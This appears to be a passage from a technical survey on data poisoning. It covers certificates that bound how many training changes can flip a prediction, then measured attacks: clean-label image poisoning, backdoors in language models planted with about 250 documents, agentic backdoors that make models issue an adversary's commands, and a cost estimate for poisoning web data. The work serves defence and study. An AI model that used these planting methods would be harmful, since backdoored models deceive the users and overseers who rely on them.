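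The remaining way to get larger certificates is to find learners that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, models with augmentation reached the same accuracy with about half as many images. Twice as many models could then vote, and the certificates roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy. On a traffic-sign dataset, the models needed a quarter to a third as many images, and the certificates more than tripled.

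They also examined a nearest-neighbour defence that had tolerated much more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when low clean accuracy was acceptable. The conjecture suggests that such a defence must contain a data-efficient learner. They built a learner that takes a vote among the training images within a fixed distance of the test image, measured with hand-designed features. When they applied this learner to separate partitions of the training data and took a vote over the results, the combined defence was about as robust as the original.

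The coin example shows that the largest certificate can come from parts too small to train an accurate model. If each part holds 4,100 labels, 243 models vote, about 90% of them correctly, and the certificate is about 97 flips. If each part holds a single label, each model is right only 51% of the time, but there are a million models and the certificate is nearly 10,000 flips. Levine and Feizi found a milder form of this effect on MNIST, where models trained on 20 images gave a larger median certificate than models trained on 50.

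### Computing the exact certificate

For a learner with no known structure, finding the optimal certificate requires training on every dataset the adversary could produce. This is infeasible even when the adversary can only flip labels, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten labels out of 1,000.

Some learners allow a shortcut. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, it is enough to count votes, and the bank can count the records between its cutoff and an applicant. For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues proved an NP-completeness result that makes a shortcut unlikely, at least for their version of robustness.

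Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, computed exact certificates against label flips for very wide neural networks. With a suitable loss function, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. The prediction is the sign of a sum like the one that Mohgaonkar and colleagues used, with labels yᵢ and similarities Qᵢ, but each example also has a weight αᵢ:

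y₁α₁Q₁ + y₂α₂Q₂ + … + yₙαₙQₙ.

Training determines the weights, which lie between 0 and a constant. The difficulty is that every flip also changes them. The method deals with this in three steps:

1. The training problem is convex, so a known list of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. These conditions replace the instruction to retrain.
2. The conditions contain products such as yᵢαᵢ. Because yᵢ has only two possible values and αᵢ is bounded, linear inequalities can express each product without any approximation.
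3. A solver searches over all permitted labels and weights for the lowest value of the sum above (or the highest, if the original prediction was negative). If the sign cannot change, the prediction is safe.

The result is a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can prove that they have found the best solution, but the time they need grows exponentially in the worst case. With n labelled examples, the program has 3n yes-or-no variables and about n² products of labels and weights. For 100 examples, that means 300 variables and 10,000 products, but 50,000 examples would need 2.5 billion products. The method therefore suits graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their features and connections, because often only a few nodes have labels. For a neural network of finite width, the guarantee holds only with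 high probability and only if the network is wide enough.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes an entire training run in one mixed-integer program, so it does not need to assume that the network is very wide. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the adversary changed it, and the sum of these variables may not exceed b. Further constraints describe every gradient step and the final prediction. The program also needs a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is active on each example at each step. A network with ten hidden neurons, trained for 50 steps on batches of 100, needs 50,000 of these activation variables. The constraints also multiply unknown weights by unknown activations, which makes the problem harder than a linear one.

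The paper's experiments achieve exact certification for small linear models. The certificate covers one random seed and one order of the data, and it assumes each changed example stays in its original place in the batches. When a prediction is not safe, the solution is a best possible attack. Such solutions can show where faster methods lose precision.

### How loose the fast bounds are

The vote-margin certificate can be far smaller than the exact one because its formula assumes that a single replacement can switch a vote. Suppose the bank has 100,000 records split into 700 parts of about 143 each, and every model minimises disagreements. All 700 models approve an applicant ranked 0.60, so the vote-margin certificate is 349 replacements. But each part has about 14 records between the true cutoff and this applicant, so switching its vote takes about seven replacements. An adversary who picks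 the 350 easiest parts still needs roughly 2,000 replacements, so the vote-margin certificate is about a sixth of the exact one. A single disagreement-minimising model trained on all the records would withstand about 5,000 replacements for this applicant.

For an ordinary neural network, the exact certificate is usually unknown, but a proof gives a lower bound on it and any successful attack gives an upper bound.

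### Measuring the attack in time

No certificate, exact or not, can show how many changes the adversary made. In the argument with D and D′, an operator who considers both distributions possible cannot detect the attack by any test on the data. Operators therefore have to estimate the budget from other evidence, and they may find it easier to estimate how long an intruder had access than how many records the intruder changed. A partition vote can use an estimate of access time if each part holds the records from one period. Suppose the bank trains a separate model on each of the last 60 months of records, and 45 models approve an applicant while 15 refuse. By the vote-margin formula, the decision stays the same if the adversary changed records in at most 14 of those months, no matter how many records were replaced or inserted.

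The guarantee is stronger if the adversary's access was continuous. Suppose every fourth month's model refuses. The adversary has to switch 15 approvals to force a tie, and the shortest unbroken period containing 15 approvals is 19 months. The decision is therefore safe against any continuous intrusion of up to 18 months.

This requires reliable dates, because an intruder who could backdate records could reach every part. The certificate is also weak against a small but persistent attack, since one record in each of 15 months might be enough to change the decision. With 700 parts instead of 60, the bank could certify many more scattered changes. Old models may also be inaccurate if borrowers' behaviour has changed.

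### Certifying many predictions together

Certificates for single predictions assume that the adversary can choose a new attack for each test point. But an operator usually trains a model once and uses it for many predictions, so the adversary must attack all of them with the same poisoned dataset. A *joint certificate* (also called a collective certificate) bounds how many predictions in a given set a single attack can spoil.

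For the bank with 1,000 records and a budget of ten, a joint guarantee could cover about 98% of decisions, compared with 96% for individual certificates. On the two circles, when an adversary controls 3% of the data, individual certificates for an accurate learner would cover almost none of the points. A joint guarantee could cover about 94%, because the classical bound for minimising disagreements limits the total error from any one attack to about 6% when the sample is large.

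Sabanayagam and colleagues compute exact joint certificates by requiring the same flipped labels to apply to every test point. In the Karate Club, a small social network, they found that one flipped label can reduce the accuracy of a standard graph neural network by 50%. On every dataset they studied, the worst-case accuracy of most graph neural networks plateaued at intermediate flip budgets.

The program for entire training runs can also maximise the number of errors on a test set. Such joint certificates help an operator who cares about total errors, but they do not protect a particular applicant, because a guarantee that at least 98% of decisions are safe does not identify which ones.

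## What attacks achieve against ordinary learners

Random subsampling and partition votes protect a learner against any sublinear budget, but a typical system trains one model on all its data. Experiments can measure how much damage an adversary does to such a model. But a failed attack does not prove that a prediction is safe, because a better attack might have succeeded.

### Nearest neighbours and small networks

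Gao and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST in 2021, with 10,000 test images. They could calculate a nearest-neighbour classifier's robustness exactly, as half the margin of the vote, rounded up, with a tie counted as a success for the adversary. With K = 300 neighbours, 260 correct votes and 30 for the runner-up, the margin is 230 and the robustness is 115.

Robustness grew almost in proportion to K, while clean accuracy fell slightly. For large K, the classifier got about 80% of the test images right even when the best possible attack replaced 100 training examples (0.17% of the data). This requires K to be above 200, because a prediction survives 100 replacements only if its margin is at least 201. Deletions did much less harm than replacements, because the next nearest example takes the deleted neighbour's place and usually has the same label.

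There is no known efficient way to find the best attack on a neural network, so Gao and colleagues used a heuristic that inserts b copies of the test image, labelled with the model's second choice, into the training set. They tried it on logistic regression, two small two-layer networks and AlexNet, a larger image network from 2012. The networks were more accurate on clean data than nearest-neighbour voting with a large K, but less robust to poisoning.

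Their explanation is that accurate models fit their training data closely, including the planted examples. After a single insertion, a model that fits every training example must give the test image the planted label, unless that image also appears in the genuine data. In a nearest-neighbour vote, the same insertion contributes only one of the K votes.

Networks trained with dropout or L2 regularisation, two standard ways to stop a network from fitting its data too closely, had higher clean accuracy than the plain network but did worse under attack. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights.

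These were small models, and the heuristic gives only an upper bound on their robustness. A better attack could lower the networks' accuracy further and change how they rank. But an operator who looked for repeated images with suspicious labels could easily find this particular poison.

Gupta and colleagues measured robustness in label flips and derived upper and lower bounds on it for linear classifiers. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, found the minimum number of flips for each part and added up the results. This works because a classifier that fits the whole relabelled dataset also fits every part of it. If each of ten parts needs at least two flips, the whole dataset needs at least 20.

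A separate learning procedure finds an actual set of flips, which gives the upper bound. Across 15 public datasets, average robustness was as low as 3%.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

Most experiments on larger networks use *clean-label* attacks, in which the adversary changes training images too slightly for a person to notice and leaves their labels alone. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) introduced an early attack of this kind. The attack was designed for a victim who reuses an existing network to extract features and trains only a new final layer. The poisoned images resembled the test image in those features but looked like ordinary members of another class.

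Later attacks also worked on networks trained from scratch. One of the best known is gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues published in *Witches' Brew* (2021). It alters training images so that they change the network's weights in roughly the same direction as the test image with the wrong label would.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared such attacks in a 2021 benchmark that researchers still use. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, follows the benchmark by poisoning 500 images in CIFAR-10 (1% of the training set) and 250 in Tiny ImageNet (0.25% of 100,000 training images), and reports each result over 20 trials with different targets. If the true success rate is 80%, an estimate from 20 trials has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

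Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of trials in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* Their adversary knows the training data, the network's design, the training method and the test image. It replaces 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) with slightly altered versions, and it succeeds only if the network predicts one particular wrong class for the test image. The researchers used gradient matching to attack each of 100 test images of planes nine times, once for each other class. They trained eight networks from different random starting points on each poisoned dataset.

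The average success rate was 78.94%, but the results varied widely. The attack fooled all eight networks in 58.67% of the 900 cases and at most three in 17.44%.

Xu and colleagues note that attacks succeed far less often when the adversary does not fully know the learner's model and has to design the poison on a substitute. They also point out that attacking is easier when the adversary can replace training images rather than only add them, because replacement also removes genuine examples.

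The success rate also depends on the attack used. In one test, the victim trained only a final layer on 2,500 images, of which the attacker could poison 25, or 1%. The network classified all the target images correctly when there was no attack. The 2018 method succeeded on 1.2% of the hardest targets and 28.4% of the easiest. Bullseye polytope, a method from 2021, succeeded on 49.8% of the hardest and 94.7% of the easiest. Testing only the older attack would have made the hardest targets seem almost completely safe.

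### Why some images are easier targets

Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data to separate hard targets from easy ones. They recorded each network's prediction for each test image after each of 40 passes over the data, then calculated the share of these 4,000 predictions that were correct. Images with a high share were usually harder to attack. At a 1% budget, attacks on planes succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 images with the highest shares and 93.83% of the time for the 50 with the lowest.

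Part of this gap could be trivial, because a network may already give an image the wrong label that the adversary wants. A second comparison avoided this problem by using only planes that the finished network classified correctly with near certainty. The adversary wanted them labeled "bird". The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on planes for which an average of 99.6% of the predictions made during training had been correct, and 90.5% of the time on planes for which the average was 92.5%. Training history therefore helped identify the more vulnerable images even when the finished network was nearly certain about all of them.

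This fits the theory of concentration attacks, which work against any test point that the learner gets wrong for a small share of clean training sets. The match is loose because Xu and colleagues varied the starting point and the stage of training instead of the training set.

The difference between hard and easy targets was clearest with small budgets. The next table gives the results for images of dogs.

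| Poisoned images | Share of the data | Success on hard targets | Success on easy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Even 50 images are far more than the nine insertions or deletions that the median partition-vote certificate covered on CIFAR-10. But the comparison is indirect, because these attacks target a single network and the certificates apply only to votes.

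In another test on ten hard targets, larger budgets brought little improvement. The success rate was 64% with 500 poisoned images, 78% with 1,000 and 73% with 2,500. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends largely on the target. But an ideal adversary never does worse with a larger budget, since it can leave part of the budget unused. The plateau may reflect a weakness of gradient matching, and does not show that these targets are safe.

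The training history also predicts attack success only weakly outside the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen test images from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51. On Tiny ImageNet, with 50 poisoned images (0.05% of the data), gradient matching often did worst on the images that should have been easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect this happened because 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes well.

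They also tested two measures that depend on the label the adversary wants. The first is the size of the smallest single training step on the test image, with that wrong label, that makes a clean network predict it. The second is a lower bound on the share of poison needed to reach the network that this step produces. For planes, this bound averaged about 0.2% of the data. It is not a certificate, because the adversary might need less poison to reach different parameters that also misclassify the test image. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives the same warning about lower bounds for attacks on groups of similar inputs.

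### A fixed number of documents in language models

The best-known recent result on how many changes an attack needs concerns *backdoors*, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A backdoor attack is not instance-targeted poisoning, because it affects any input that contains the trigger rather than aiming at one known test point.

To study backdoors in language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

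The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though this share fell by a factor of about 22.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

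These experiments do not contradict the theorem that PAC-learnable classes stay learnable under sublinear budgets, such as a fixed number of documents. The theorem guarantees that a suitable learner exists, but ordinary training may not be one. It also covers only test points drawn from the clean distribution, where inputs with the trigger almost never occur, so a model can be wrong on every input with the trigger without a noticeable rise in its clean error.

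The rarity of the trigger may also explain why more clean data does not dilute the poison. Suppose a linear model has an input feature that is zero in every clean example. A single poisoned example can then determine that feature's weight, because the clean examples, however many there are, do not constrain it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can plant a backdoor in such models, even if the adversary does not know the individual training examples.

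A typical point on the two circles is isolated in this way, so a few flips can fool a disagreement-minimising learner at any sample size. A bank applicant far from the cutoff is not isolated, because genuine records contradict the poison. The language-model results show that a tiny poisoning rate does not guarantee safety, but not that a constant number of changes can spoil any chosen prediction.

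Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), using models that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens and used only clean data in all later stages. They counted an attack as successful if the finished model issued the adversary's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

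| Parameters | Success with an ordinary text trigger | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On test prompts without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored almost the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the increase in success came from model size, not a change in the number or share of poisoned documents. The largest model still showed some of the behaviour at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a similar amount, 420,000 tokens, although the two studies measured different behaviours.

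An adversary who plants text on the web cannot be sure that it will reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through web comments would succeed. At that rate, an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents can still be a large operation, since getting 250 into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

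The poisoned share does matter for the overall quality of a language model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how poison affects a model's predictions on clean text, not backdoors. It used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the share. If the training objective changes smoothly with the share, the power should in theory be 2, because a small shift away from the best parameters causes an error proportional to the square of that shift. The measured power was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.
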